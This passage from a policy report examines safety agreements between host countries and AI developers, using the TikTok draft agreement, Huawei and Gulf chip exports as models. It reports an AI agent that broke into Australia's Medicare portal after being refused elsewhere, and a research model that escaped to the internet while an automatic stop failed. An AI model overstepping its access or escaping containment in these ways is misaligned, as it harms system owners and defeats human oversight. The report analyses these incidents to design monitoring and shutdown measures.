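| Code reading | Find flaws in the software around the model | Source code and a way to match it to what is running | High | Moderate, mainly for filters and monitoring |
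| Capability test | Measure what the model can do | Queries, preferably without safeguards | Moderate, since it measures a rival's progress but not its intentions | High |
| Safeguard test | See whether users can get dangerous help | Queries to the finished product | Low | High for closed models, low for open-weight ones |
| Hijacking test | See whether outsiders can take over an agent | Queries and a simulated workplace | High | High |
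| Political content test | Look for a foreign state's influence on answers | Queries | Moderate | Low |
| Tendency test | See what the model does unasked | Queries, full transcripts and preferably the model's reasoning | Low against a secret trigger | High for common behaviour, low for rare behaviour |
| Review of records and monitoring | Check how the developer trained the model and what it has done in use | Documents, logs and staff | Moderate, since a developer under state orders could falsify them | High, if the developer is honest and searches well |
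| Interpretability | Look for warning signs in internal activity | The weights, or the developer's help | Low so far, though it might one day expose a trigger | Moderate, as a supplement to other tests |

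## Monitoring and enforcement under the proposed TikTok agreement

Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but a government also needs a way to make the developer respond. Huawei's inspectors reported faults for years but could rarely force a repair. In 2021 and 2022, American officials and TikTok negotiated a mitigation agreement that would have given outsiders much stronger powers, including the power to take the app offline. The government rejected the final draft, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

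ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, bought a video app called Musical.ly in 2017 and relaunched it in the United States as TikTok. CFIUS began asking about the purchase in 2019, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued, and the court paused the case while the two sides looked for an alternative. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations in those talks, according to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). The draft agreement of 23 August 2022 later became public, with some redactions, in the case's *Joint Appendix* at the U.S. Supreme Court.

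### Approved managers and three classes of data

Under the draft agreement, ByteDance would have moved TikTok's most sensitive American work into a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS). ByteDance would have owned USDS indirectly and paid its costs, but could not have tried to influence its operations except where the agreement allowed. USDS would have had three directors, normally American citizens with no other nationality and no past or present ties to ByteDance. The U.S. government could have rejected any candidate for the board and would also have had to approve senior managers.

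USDS would also have employed a security officer to oversee compliance. The agreement would have barred USDS from removing the officer without giving the government a chance to object, and from cutting the officer's pay for trying to enforce the agreement.

The draft divided information about American users into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Could ByteDance receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data | Passwords, private messages, viewing history, location, typing patterns | Only through limited procedures |
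| Excepted data | Technical statistics, some shopping records, data that creators chose to share | Yes |
| Public data | Public videos and comments | Yes |

Protected data would have stayed protected even with people's names removed. But some information about Americans would still have gone to ByteDance under the second and third classes.

### Oracle and the third-party monitor

The draft made Oracle, an American cloud-computing company, TikTok's "Trusted Technology Provider". Oracle would have stored the data and inspected the code. A separate third-party monitor would have checked whether everyone, including Oracle, was following the agreement.

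| Body | Main job | Government's control over it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Store data, inspect code, block suspicious traffic | Could object to its contract or its replacement |
| Source code inspector | Look for flaws independently of Oracle | Could object to the appointment and change how often it reported |
| Third-party monitor | Check compliance and attend USDS board meetings | Could object to the appointment, give it instructions and have it dismissed |

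Oracle would have had 180 days from when USDS began work to finish its first inspection. USDS could have taken 180 days to set up, so the first full inspection might have ended almost a year after the parties signed. ByteDance could have continued updating the code in the meantime, provided this didn't delay the inspection.

After that, Oracle would have inspected every change to the app before users received it. For the systems behind the app, it could have inspected a change up to 30 days after TikTok started using it. If Oracle suspected malicious code, it would have told the government and the monitor before telling ByteDance.

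Under the proposed agreement, only USDS and Oracle could have compiled the source code. This would have avoided the biggest technical problem at Banbury, which was checking that the installed programs matched the source code.

USDS would have paid the monitor, but the monitor would have owed its legal duty of loyalty to the government. The monitor would have had to report any actual or potential violation within a day and write an annual summary that the companies couldn't see. The auditors under the 2026 White House accord, by contrast, report to the developers' own boards.

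Ama Adams, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, considered the inspection rights and third-party monitor in the proposed TikTok agreement somewhat typical of such agreements. But Adams had never seen language go so far in "setting up a structure that has allegiance to the United States" (Ropes & Gray, 2023).

### When the government could stop TikTok

The draft listed twelve events that would have required the companies to cut off American users within three days. They included:

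- releasing code that Oracle had not inspected
- blocking Oracle's inspections
- failing to give USDS or Oracle enough money
- deliberately keeping protected data after the deadline for deleting it
- failing to obtain an approval that the Chinese government required

In some cases the government could have decided a stop wasn't necessary. Once a stop began, TikTok would have needed the government's written consent to resume service.

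Oracle would have had a similar power to suspend the service if ByteDance refused to make a code change that the agreement required and Oracle found no other adequate solution. Oracle would have had to give two to four days' notice, and a majority of USDS's security committee could have overruled it.

None of the twelve events concerned what TikTok's algorithm showed people. Oracle would have checked whether the algorithm worked as its documentation described, but a finding against TikTok could not have rested "solely on outcome-based evidence". If Oracle had found that videos criticising Beijing almost never reached American users, it would also have needed evidence from the software or data that the algorithm wasn't working as documented. The reason for this rule was that an algorithm that learns from users can produce lopsided results without anybody interfering, but the rule would have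 made subtle manipulation hard to prove.

### Why the government rejected the draft

The D.C. Circuit recorded the government's reasons for rejecting the agreement in December 2024, when it upheld a new law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or stop operating it in the United States. The most basic reasons were that some American data would still have gone to China and that ByteDance's executives would have kept some control over the American business. Officials also said they lacked the visibility and resources to monitor compliance, so they would have had to rely on ByteDance, which they did not trust, to comply.

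Officials had doubts about each safeguard. They thought ByteDance might get around the measures for anonymizing data, and that USDS employees might give in to pressure from their parent company. After long technical discussions with Oracle, they also doubted that its code review would be good enough.

The government argued that China could still exert influence through the platform's commercial features even if Oracle could verify "every line of Source Code". The court didn't explain which features, but one possible example is "heating", which TikTok's staff use to promote chosen videos for commercial or other reasons. The code would look the same whether they were promoting a singer or a politician whom Beijing liked. TikTok could answer that USDS signed off on promotion decisions in the United States, but that safeguard depended on USDS being independent.

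The two sides also disagreed about the government's stop power. TikTok called it a "kill switch" of unparalleled magnitude for a CFIUS agreement. The government replied that it couldn't use the power just because its intelligence agencies thought there was a danger. This limit mattered because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024), China would have an incentive to exploit TikTok at moments of extreme importance.

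The judges treated the agreement's adequacy as a question of national security judgement, on which courts should defer to the government, and did not independently decide that the agreement would have failed. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, although it said ByteDance had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands.

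### The joint venture that followed

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, relying on the government's interest in protecting Americans' data. Three days later President Trump told the attorney general to delay enforcement. In January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American business. Oracle, Silver Lake (an American investment firm) and MGX (an Emirati investor) each hold 15%, and ByteDance has 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit, according to The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok’s Journey to the West*.

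ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, which can retrain it on American users' data. Critics question whether this changes much, because ByteDance may still be able to influence what people see. The Race to the Bottom also notes that MGX's co-founder G42, an Emirati AI company, has ties to Chinese companies.

The new owners have more independence than the old subsidiary would have had, because ByteDance no longer owns most of the business. But retraining an algorithm doesn't necessarily remove everything its original developer put in, and the joint venture may still need ByteDance's engineers. The 2022 draft prohibited any deal that would give Oracle a stake in the companies it was inspecting. Oracle now makes money if TikTok does well, which gives it a reason not to find expensive problems.

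### Agreements the government accepted

CFIUS was monitoring about 250 mitigation agreements and similar conditions at the end of 2023. So the American government is often willing to rely on monitoring, though most of those agreements cover businesses much less politically sensitive than TikTok.

T-Mobile, an American phone company whose main owner is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement with CFIUS in 2018 to get approval for its merger with a rival, Sprint. In 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data, and it was slow to report some of the incidents. In 2024 CFIUS announced that it had fined the company $60 million, its largest penalty up to then. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger.

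The case is a useful comparison for AI because a company from a friendly country had made a mistake and then failed to report it properly. Nobody thought Germany had ordered T-Mobile to mishandle the data. The penalty came slowly and was small for a company with annual revenue of nearly $80 billion. A developer rushing to release a model might accept a fine of that size as a cost of doing business.

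### Adapting the draft for an AI developer

Suppose an American developer wants to train and run models in a British data centre, and Britain asks for a safety agreement in return for a fast grid connection. Britain would probably have to put the terms in a contract, because investment-review laws often don't cover a new data centre.

Approved managers would do little to make the model safer. A British director with a security clearance can't predict a model's behaviour any better than a capable American can. The protection for the security officer would be more useful. If the developer couldn't dismiss its head of safety without telling the British government, that person would find it easier to report a bad test result just before a launch.

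Separating classes of data would protect British users' privacy, but it wouldn't stop a model from helping a criminal or attacking a computer. A related part of the TikTok draft might help prevent such attacks. Oracle would have monitored the traffic between TikTok's American systems and the outside world, and blocked anything unexpected. The same arrangement could catch an AI agent trying to leave its test environment, if the monitor could recognise the traffic and act quickly.

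Inspecting an AI company's code would have the same weakness that American officials saw in Oracle's review of TikTok's code, only more so. An outside monitor would therefore also need test results, agents' logs and access to staff. METR already has some of this access at Anthropic, but a contract would let the host country require it and receive the findings directly.

Choosing the monitor would be difficult. A cloud company that runs the developer's models would know the systems well, but Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. The TikTok draft's ban on such stakes would be worth keeping. An independent testing organisation would have fewer conflicts of interest but might not have enough staff to watch a large data centre all the time.

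### Stopping a model after a test or an incident

A stop power could give the host a penalty between a critical report and a ban, which the British officials supervising Huawei lacked. For a busy 100-megawatt data centre earning nearly $200 million a month, a three-day stop would cost about $20 million. The developer could avoid further losses by fixing the problem.

The events that trigger a stop would have to be different from TikTok's. Most of the twelve concerned the companies' failure to follow procedures, but an AI developer can follow every procedure and still produce a dangerous model. A safety agreement could use triggers like these:

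| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A test shows that the model has passed an agreed limit for hacking ability | Restrict the model to people investigating the result | A different test disproves the result, or the developer adds adequate safeguards |
| An agent breaks into an outside computer | Cut off similar agents' internet access | The developer finds the cause and shows that the repair works |
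| The developer runs a version the monitor hasn't tested | Stop that version | The monitor tests it |
| The developer withholds logs or blocks an inspection | Pause any expansion of training | The monitor gets access |

The TikTok draft lacked the first two triggers. Both depend on outcomes, which were not sufficient evidence against TikTok's algorithm under the draft. For AI models, outcomes are often the best evidence available. If an agent has broken into a hospital's computers, the host shouldn't have to show that the developer's documentation was wrong before stopping the agent.

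Test results can be wrong, though. Suppose the monitor runs 20 tests a month, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly showing that a safe model has exceeded the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%. If the agreement requires a second positive test before a full stop, the chance of a mistaken stop in a year is about 2%.

The second test also makes it easier to miss a real danger. If each test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The monitor could reduce that risk by restricting the model during the retest and investigating any disagreement between the tests. It should also use a different method the second time, because repeating a badly designed test may repeat the error.

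TikTok's three-day deadline would be too slow for an AI agent that was already attacking other computers. The monitor would need authority to cut the agent's internet access immediately, followed by a quick review in case the decision was wrong. Test results could usually wait a little longer, especially if only a few employees were using the model.

The host also has to decide whether to stop the model only at the British data centre or everywhere. If the agreement covers only the data centre, the developer can run the same model in Texas. The developer could promise to pause the model everywhere, but Britain could enforce that promise mainly by threatening the developer's British business. A stop is therefore most useful when the developer needs the British site or when the danger comes from agents running there.

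### A trusted firm that may make mistakes

The American government's main objection to the TikTok agreement was that it would have to trust ByteDance. A safety agreement with a developer that wants to prevent accidents avoids much of that problem. The developer can report worrying results to the monitor, explain its systems and suggest better tests. The monitor can check a sample of the records instead of assuming that all of them might be false.

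Such a firm still needs monitoring. T-Mobile failed to report some incidents promptly, and Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests missed an incident that the company found later. An outside monitor might have noticed lapses like these sooner, but it would help less if it misunderstood the model in the same way as the developer.

Officials who trust a company may also accept its explanations too easily or hesitate to stop a popular service. A developer that is honest about most things may play down a bad result when a release is worth billions. The agreement should therefore set the triggers and the monitor's access before either side knows which results will be inconvenient.

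A developer's home government can also stop it from keeping its commitments. The TikTok draft would have held ByteDance to its promises even if a foreign government prevented it from keeping them. An American developer might refuse a similar clause, because the US government could order it not to share a model with British testers. A fairer clause could excuse the developer from damages when it couldn't resist such an order, but still let Britain pause the untested model.

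On balance, these agreements are more promising for trusted developers than for distrusted ones. ByteDance's monitor had to guard against deception by a company that might be acting for a powerful state, while a host country monitoring most American AI developers would mainly be looking for errors and commercial shortcuts. Those are easier to find if the company cooperates, but T-Mobile's experience suggests that a signed promise and an occasional fine aren't enough.

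### Government officials and a speech platform

The draft TikTok agreement would have given American officials considerable influence over a platform where millions of people discuss politics. They could have blocked changes to TikTok's moderation policies, according to ETCentric's *Plans for TikTok Containment Would Give Feds Broad Power*, which summarises a Forbes report. Reason's *U.S. Emulates Communist China in New TikTok Draft Agreement* reports that the security committee's first duty would have been to national security as the executive branch defined it.

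The D.C. Circuit thought that involving the government in TikTok's daily operations would "raise its own set of First Amendment questions". It compared the arrangement to the one in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let postal officials hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The judges reasoned that a forced sale would end Chinese control without leaving American officials to supervise the platform.

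Unlike with TikTok, a sale wouldn't resolve concerns about AI safety, because the new owner would have the same model. People use chatbots to ask about elections, religion and war, so a government that could switch a chatbot off might be tempted to punish answers it disliked. A safety agreement should therefore not let political content trigger a shutdown. For example, CAISI's comparison of models' answers with Chinese government narratives may be useful research, but it would be a dangerous basis for shutting a model down.

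Breaking into a computer is an easier case, since a rule against it doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. Instructions for making a poison are harder, because they are both information and practical help with a crime. A host could limit that trigger to detailed help with a short list of serious harms and let the developer appeal to a court. The host should leave the developer's other content policies alone, including those on political answers, which officials might most want to change.

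## Measures that serve both security and safety

A host government can avoid some arguments about a foreign firm's loyalty by choosing conditions that would be worth having whether or not the firm is loyal. Five conditions can be justified on both security and safety grounds. A *run* here means one continuous job in which a developer trains or tests a model.

| Measure | Security reason | Safety reason | Who can verify it | Where the purposes part |
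|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | A rival state can't copy the model | Criminals can't run a copy without safeguards | Outside security testers with access to the site | The developer's own copy behaves as before |
| Isolate training runs from the internet | Hackers have fewer ways in | A misbehaving model has fewer ways out | Inspectors who can see the site's network traffic | Customers will want the finished model online |
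| Report incidents by a deadline | The host can repair its networks | Others learn how models fail | Victims, and auditors who search the developer's logs | Security favours confidential reports, safety favours sharing them |
| Check who large compute customers are | Front companies for a distrusted state are easier to find | Officials know who could train a dangerous model | The cloud company, with spot checks by the government | A trusted customer can train a dangerous model |
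| Keep the ability to halt a run | The host can stop a firm that is acting on foreign orders | Somebody can stop a model that is doing harm | A monitor who orders surprise drills | A host also fears a halt ordered from abroad |

A 2026 case in Australia involved most of these measures, because a model got out of a test and into a government computer, and the government heard about it months later.

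### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and a website where anyone can look up Medicare statistics. In June 2026, an AI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal OpenAI evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare website.

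The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026) reports that the company described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Early accounts mentioned four Australian websites, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had only normal access to public information on the other three.

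Documents the government later gave to parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Dates are in Australian time, so the break-in is dated 19 June, though it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date | Days since the break-in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
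| 11 September | 84 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | 88 | Services Australia confirms the flaw |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister tells the public |

OpenAI had sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable. OpenAI said it had discovered the break-in while reviewing its models' past misbehaviour and had been checking the facts before telling anyone. "Our models took actions we did not intend," a spokesperson said. The company published an apology on 29 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee the following week.

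Albanese's complaint was fair. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, and the portal may have had an open flaw for the whole of those 29 days. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have brought the warning forward to about 15 August. But the prime minister's office heard only after 92 days, and more than half of that time had passed before OpenAI itself noticed. Services Australia hadn't noticed either. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make discovery faster, so a host that wants early warnings also has to ask how the developer monitors its agents. In Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), the security researcher Ax Sharma similarly calls the slow detection on both sides the main lesson.

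The government itself caused another nine days of delay. A host government that requires developers to report should give them an address that somebody reads around the clock.

### A break-in without a hostile state

An outsider had reached a government server, read non-public files and written a new one. The staff of Services Australia had to find the flaw, close it and look for other damage, as they would have if the intruder had been a spy.

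For OpenAI, it was a failure of model behaviour. The agent had a harmless research question and no instruction to attack anything, but it treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around. Albanese said it "didn't accept no for an answer".

No foreign government was involved, and the developer came from one of Australia's closest allies. Checks on OpenAI's owners, local directors with security clearances, or a rule about where OpenAI stored its data would not have revealed a problem or prevented the incident. *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who thought the two sides should be able to resolve the matter because Australia wants OpenAI there.

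If the agent had belonged to a Chinese developer, the Australian government might well have mistaken the break-in for espionage, and an explanation 83 days later would have convinced few people. A prompt, detailed incident report helps a government tell an accident from an attack, a security benefit largely separate from repairing networks. TechSpot reports that the US and China have discussed a system for warning each other about dangerous AI activity, although it isn't clear how it would work.

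### Australia's response

Albanese ordered a rapid review, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, helped with a forensic investigation. The government also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Hacking laws usually require that a person knew the access was unauthorised, so they are hard to apply when an agent acts on its own. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

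On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Three matter most here:

- The government should consider compulsory reports of AI safety incidents, with deadlines, including cases where a model misbehaves without breaking into anything.
- It should look at protecting companies that report incidents and near misses promptly.
- It should consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm, if the company didn't take reasonable steps to stop it.

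The failure-to-prevent offence does not depend on what the agent or its developer intended. Australia has had a similar offence since 2024 for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials, with a defence for those that had adequate procedures. In an AI case, the parties would argue over which steps were reasonable, and a court could ask whether the developer had isolated the run, monitored it and been able to stop it. If the government specified those measures in advance, developers and prosecutors would know what standard applied.

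Protection for companies that report is harder to design. Australia already limits how officials may use what companies tell the national cyber agencies about an attack, and the review suggests something similar for AI. Without such protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing about near misses, but too much protection could let a company report late without consequences. Protecting only reports that meet the deadline would solve part of the problem.

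The government also plans an AI safety regulator, with laws to follow in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that ignore their safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or don't report incidents quickly. Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the staff for this work would come from. This is a good question because Britain could find few people even for the much narrower job of inspecting Huawei's code.

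Australia may have more leverage over future projects than over the past incident. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach has increased scrutiny of data-centre approvals. A host can still ask for the measures in the first table at the approval stage.

### OpenAI's pause and its failed stop

OpenAI had already tightened its controls once that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. For two weeks, it stopped some *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the new arrangements. Programs that ran code written by a model had to be more strongly isolated from the internet. Automatic detectors examined the model's internal activity and passed anything suspicious to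 more powerful AI investigators, which were supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert was among the most serious, staff had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and were otherwise expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI published this, a research model reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it. Monitoring flagged the escape in 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

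Training resumed in environments without live internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the new system in more detail. The company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reports.

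The September model was uncontained for about 165 minutes. If someone had ordered a stop as soon as the alarm went off and the new system had worked, the model would have been uncontained for less than 16 minutes, and detection would have taken nearly all of that time. Stopping the model even faster would help little, so OpenAI would gain more from faster detection.

A host shouldn't accept the figure of 35 seconds without a test, because OpenAI had an automatic stop in September too. A monitor could choose a run without warning, order a halt and time how long the model keeps producing output. Drills interrupt expensive work, but a developer can save its progress first, so the loss should be small. The host could also ask for a second method that doesn't depend on the developer's software, such as letting the monitor cut the site's outside connections. That would contain an agent attacking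 other computers, though the model would keep running inside the building.

A model trained in isolation, using only saved copies of web pages, may also be worse at internet research. Customers want agents to do this work, and the agent in the Medicare case was doing it. Saved copies may not show how the model reacts when a real website refuses it access. The developer still has to connect the finished product to the internet at some point, and from then on the host has to rely on the model's behaviour and on live monitoring.

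A government worried about dependence cares a great deal about who can order a shutdown. Washington's licence order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, and a better shutdown mechanism in California would make that easier to repeat. For safety, it is enough that someone responsible has a working shutdown mechanism. One compromise is to let either the host or the developer stop a run in the host's data centre, and to have the developer promise notice before it withdraws a service for any reason other than danger.

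OpenAI itself wants some of these measures to be compulsory. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and the companies that host models, to secure the systems they control. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A host country negotiating with OpenAI could put those requests in a contract, and the company would find it awkward to object.

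### American terms for chips in the Gulf

The United States already sets conditions on model weights and access for data centres outside its territory. It can do so because American companies design the best AI chips, which need an export licence for many countries. In this case, the host country's companies have to meet terms set by the supplier country.

The US government is mostly concerned about China. A Gulf company could pass chips on to Chinese buyers, rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet, or store an American model where Chinese intelligence could steal it. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement on security and compliance, worked out in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. G42 had also promised to remove Chinese equipment. The same year, the US Commerce Department created a scheme for approving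 foreign data centres in advance. Applicants had to describe their physical and computer security and identify their customers, and American officials could inspect the site.

The Trump administration kept the general approach. In May 2025 the two governments announced a plan for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its computing power was to go to American cloud companies and other approved providers, with identity checks on customers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements.

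A cloud company doesn't have to investigate every small business that rents a few chips, but it should know who rents thousands of them for months. Suppose, as a rough figure, that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. A model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations then needs 10¹¹ chip-seconds, which 35,000 chips would provide in about 33 days and 5,000 chips in about 230 days. A customer who wants to hide could split the order among several cloud companies, and only a government that sees all their records would be likely to notice.

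Limiting the speed of a site's outgoing connections helps protect a model's weights from theft. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and a thief inside the network can send out a gigabit a second. Copying the model would take a little over two hours. If the site limits the connection to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes about nine days, which gives monitors much more time to notice. Text answers take up little space, so the limit need not affect many customers. A thief might shrink the file by storing the numbers less precisely, but would still need days.

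These conditions also reduce misuse, but the terms the US government announced covered who gets the chips and models. None made delivery depend on how a model behaves. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could have perfect security and an approved American tenant, and that tenant's AI agent could still break into a hospital's computer systems.

Washington's method of enforcing the terms could still be useful to other hosts. Its customers always want the next shipment of chips, so it can withhold something valuable without shutting anything down. Britain has no advanced chips to withhold, but it could release electricity to a new data centre in four stages and require a successful halt drill, a security inspection and up-to-date model evaluations before each stage. In return, a developer would want firm deadlines for the inspections, since delay is expensive.

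### Secrecy and publication

Australia has published only the review's recommendations, and Albanese suggested that the rest was withheld for national security reasons. The government had good reason to keep quiet about the portal's flaw until Services Australia had repaired it, and perhaps about weaknesses in other systems. Safety researchers would like different information, such as what the agent tried before it broke in and whether its reasoning showed any warning signs. Other countries with similar websites could use that information too.

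The two kinds of information can often be separated. A government can publish how many times a model succeeded at an attack without publishing the attack. British officials did something like this for years in their annual reports on Huawei. A host could publish findings after a fixed period unless an official gives a reason for a longer delay. The rule would need an exception for dangerous biological results, where even a vague description might help someone cause harm.

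OpenAI has faced the same difficulty with its outside assessors. In November it began letting Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models, work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on publication and on how long assessors wait before disclosing a problem. A host government that relied on the assessors would want their findings during that period.

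### Using a capability while trying to limit it

An AI model that finds software flaws is valuable to those defending the host country's networks. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said after the review that the country should be able to use AI "to find vulnerabilities before others do". The month before, agencies had taken down several government websites for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language.

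A safety condition would limit this same ability. In September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A defence ministry could want such a model, preferably without safeguards, while the host's safety testers would want as few copies without safeguards as possible.

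Australia's Department of Home Affairs had earlier advised agencies to fix long-neglected security basics first, saying they did "not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This advice is sensible for an ordinary agency but less persuasive for the specialists who protect a whole country, since attackers will use the best model they can get.

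A host can reduce the conflict by keeping its testers separate from its hackers. A developer will lend a safety institute less if it suspects that an unguarded model will end up with an intelligence agency. An agency that finds a flaw may also keep it secret for its own operations, leaving hospitals and banks exposed. The contract could limit the institute to using the model for evaluation and require that any flaw the model finds be reported to whoever can repair it. Defenders who want to use the model can make a separate agreement, with logs that an outsider can check.

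### Where the data is stored

*Data localisation* rules require a company to store information about a country's people on servers in that country. They can be useful against a distrusted state, because officials in Beijing find it harder to seize records held in Texas or Sydney. But they have almost no effect on what a model does. An AI model gives the same dangerous answer wherever its users' records are stored, and the OpenAI agent reached the Medicare portal over the internet, so the server's country hardly mattered.

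Data localisation can make a model harder to supervise. A criminal group might spread an attack over accounts in Australia, Canada and Japan so that each account looks harmless by itself. The developer's safety team could see the pattern if it had all the records together, but not if the three countries kept them apart. However, localisation also lets local investigators obtain logs without asking a foreign court. A host country could keep that access without weakening supervision by requiring a copy of the logs at home and letting the developer's safety team search the originals abroad, with names removed where possible.

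## Who supports security conditions and who supports safety conditions

A government needs political support, as well as legal powers and good tests, to impose a condition on a foreign company. Britain removed Huawei from its 5G networks with support from the US government, British security agencies and a group of rebellious MPs. Safety conditions on American AI companies would probably lack the support of the US government, the most powerful of these supporters.

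### How Britain decided to remove Huawei

In April 2019 a leak from Britain's National Security Council revealed that Theresa May's government planned to let Huawei supply less sensitive parts of the 5G network. The United States wanted its allies to exclude the company completely. In May it put Huawei on a trade blacklist, so American firms needed a licence to supply the company, and American officials warned that countries using Huawei might receive less intelligence.

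On 28 January 2020, Boris Johnson's government announced that Huawei could stay in the UK's telecoms networks, but that operators would have to exclude high-risk vendors from the core and limit them to 35% of the access network, which includes the masts that connect phones. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had advised that the risk was manageable within such limits.

Many Conservative backbenchers disagreed. On 10 March, Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, proposed an amendment that would have removed high-risk vendors by the end of 2022. Thirty-eight Conservative MPs rebelled, and the government, which had a majority of about 80, defeated the amendment by only 24 votes. The pandemic and Beijing's new security law for Hong Kong then made Parliament more hostile to China.

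On 15 May 2020, the US Commerce Department extended its sanctions to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk from future equipment. On 14 July, Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, announced that operators would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and remove any they already had by the end of 2027.

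The operators had objected to the cost and disruption. BT and Vodafone told a parliamentary committee that replacing the equipment would take at least five years and that a faster timetable could leave customers without a signal. Vodafone estimated its own cost in the billions of pounds. Dowden estimated that the January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The operators failed to prevent the ban, but they have five years longer to comply than the rebels had wanted.

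It is hard to say which supporter mattered most. Ministers gave the sanctions as their reason, which let them change course without admitting the January decision was wrong. But they also needed Parliament to pass a telecoms security law, and the March vote suggested they might lose. Washington had tried and failed to persuade Britain to change its policy, then succeeded by restricting what Huawei could build.

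### Would the same groups support safety conditions?

If Britain required American developers to let AISI test their most capable models, the groups involved in the Huawei decision would have different interests than they did then.

| Group | Position on Huawei | Likely position on compulsory tests of American models |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Pressed for a ban | Against, especially if Britain tested first |
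| British security agencies | Accepted limits, then advised that the risk had grown | For tests of hacking ability, but wary of a dispute with Washington |
| Conservative rebels | For a faster ban | Divided, since the companies come from an ally |
| Phone operators | Against a ban on cost grounds | Mostly neutral, unless tests delayed tools they use |
| Rival suppliers | Gained orders | Divided, since the tests might apply to them too |

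The security agencies would be valuable supporters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. But these agencies depend on American intelligence and may want to use American models themselves.

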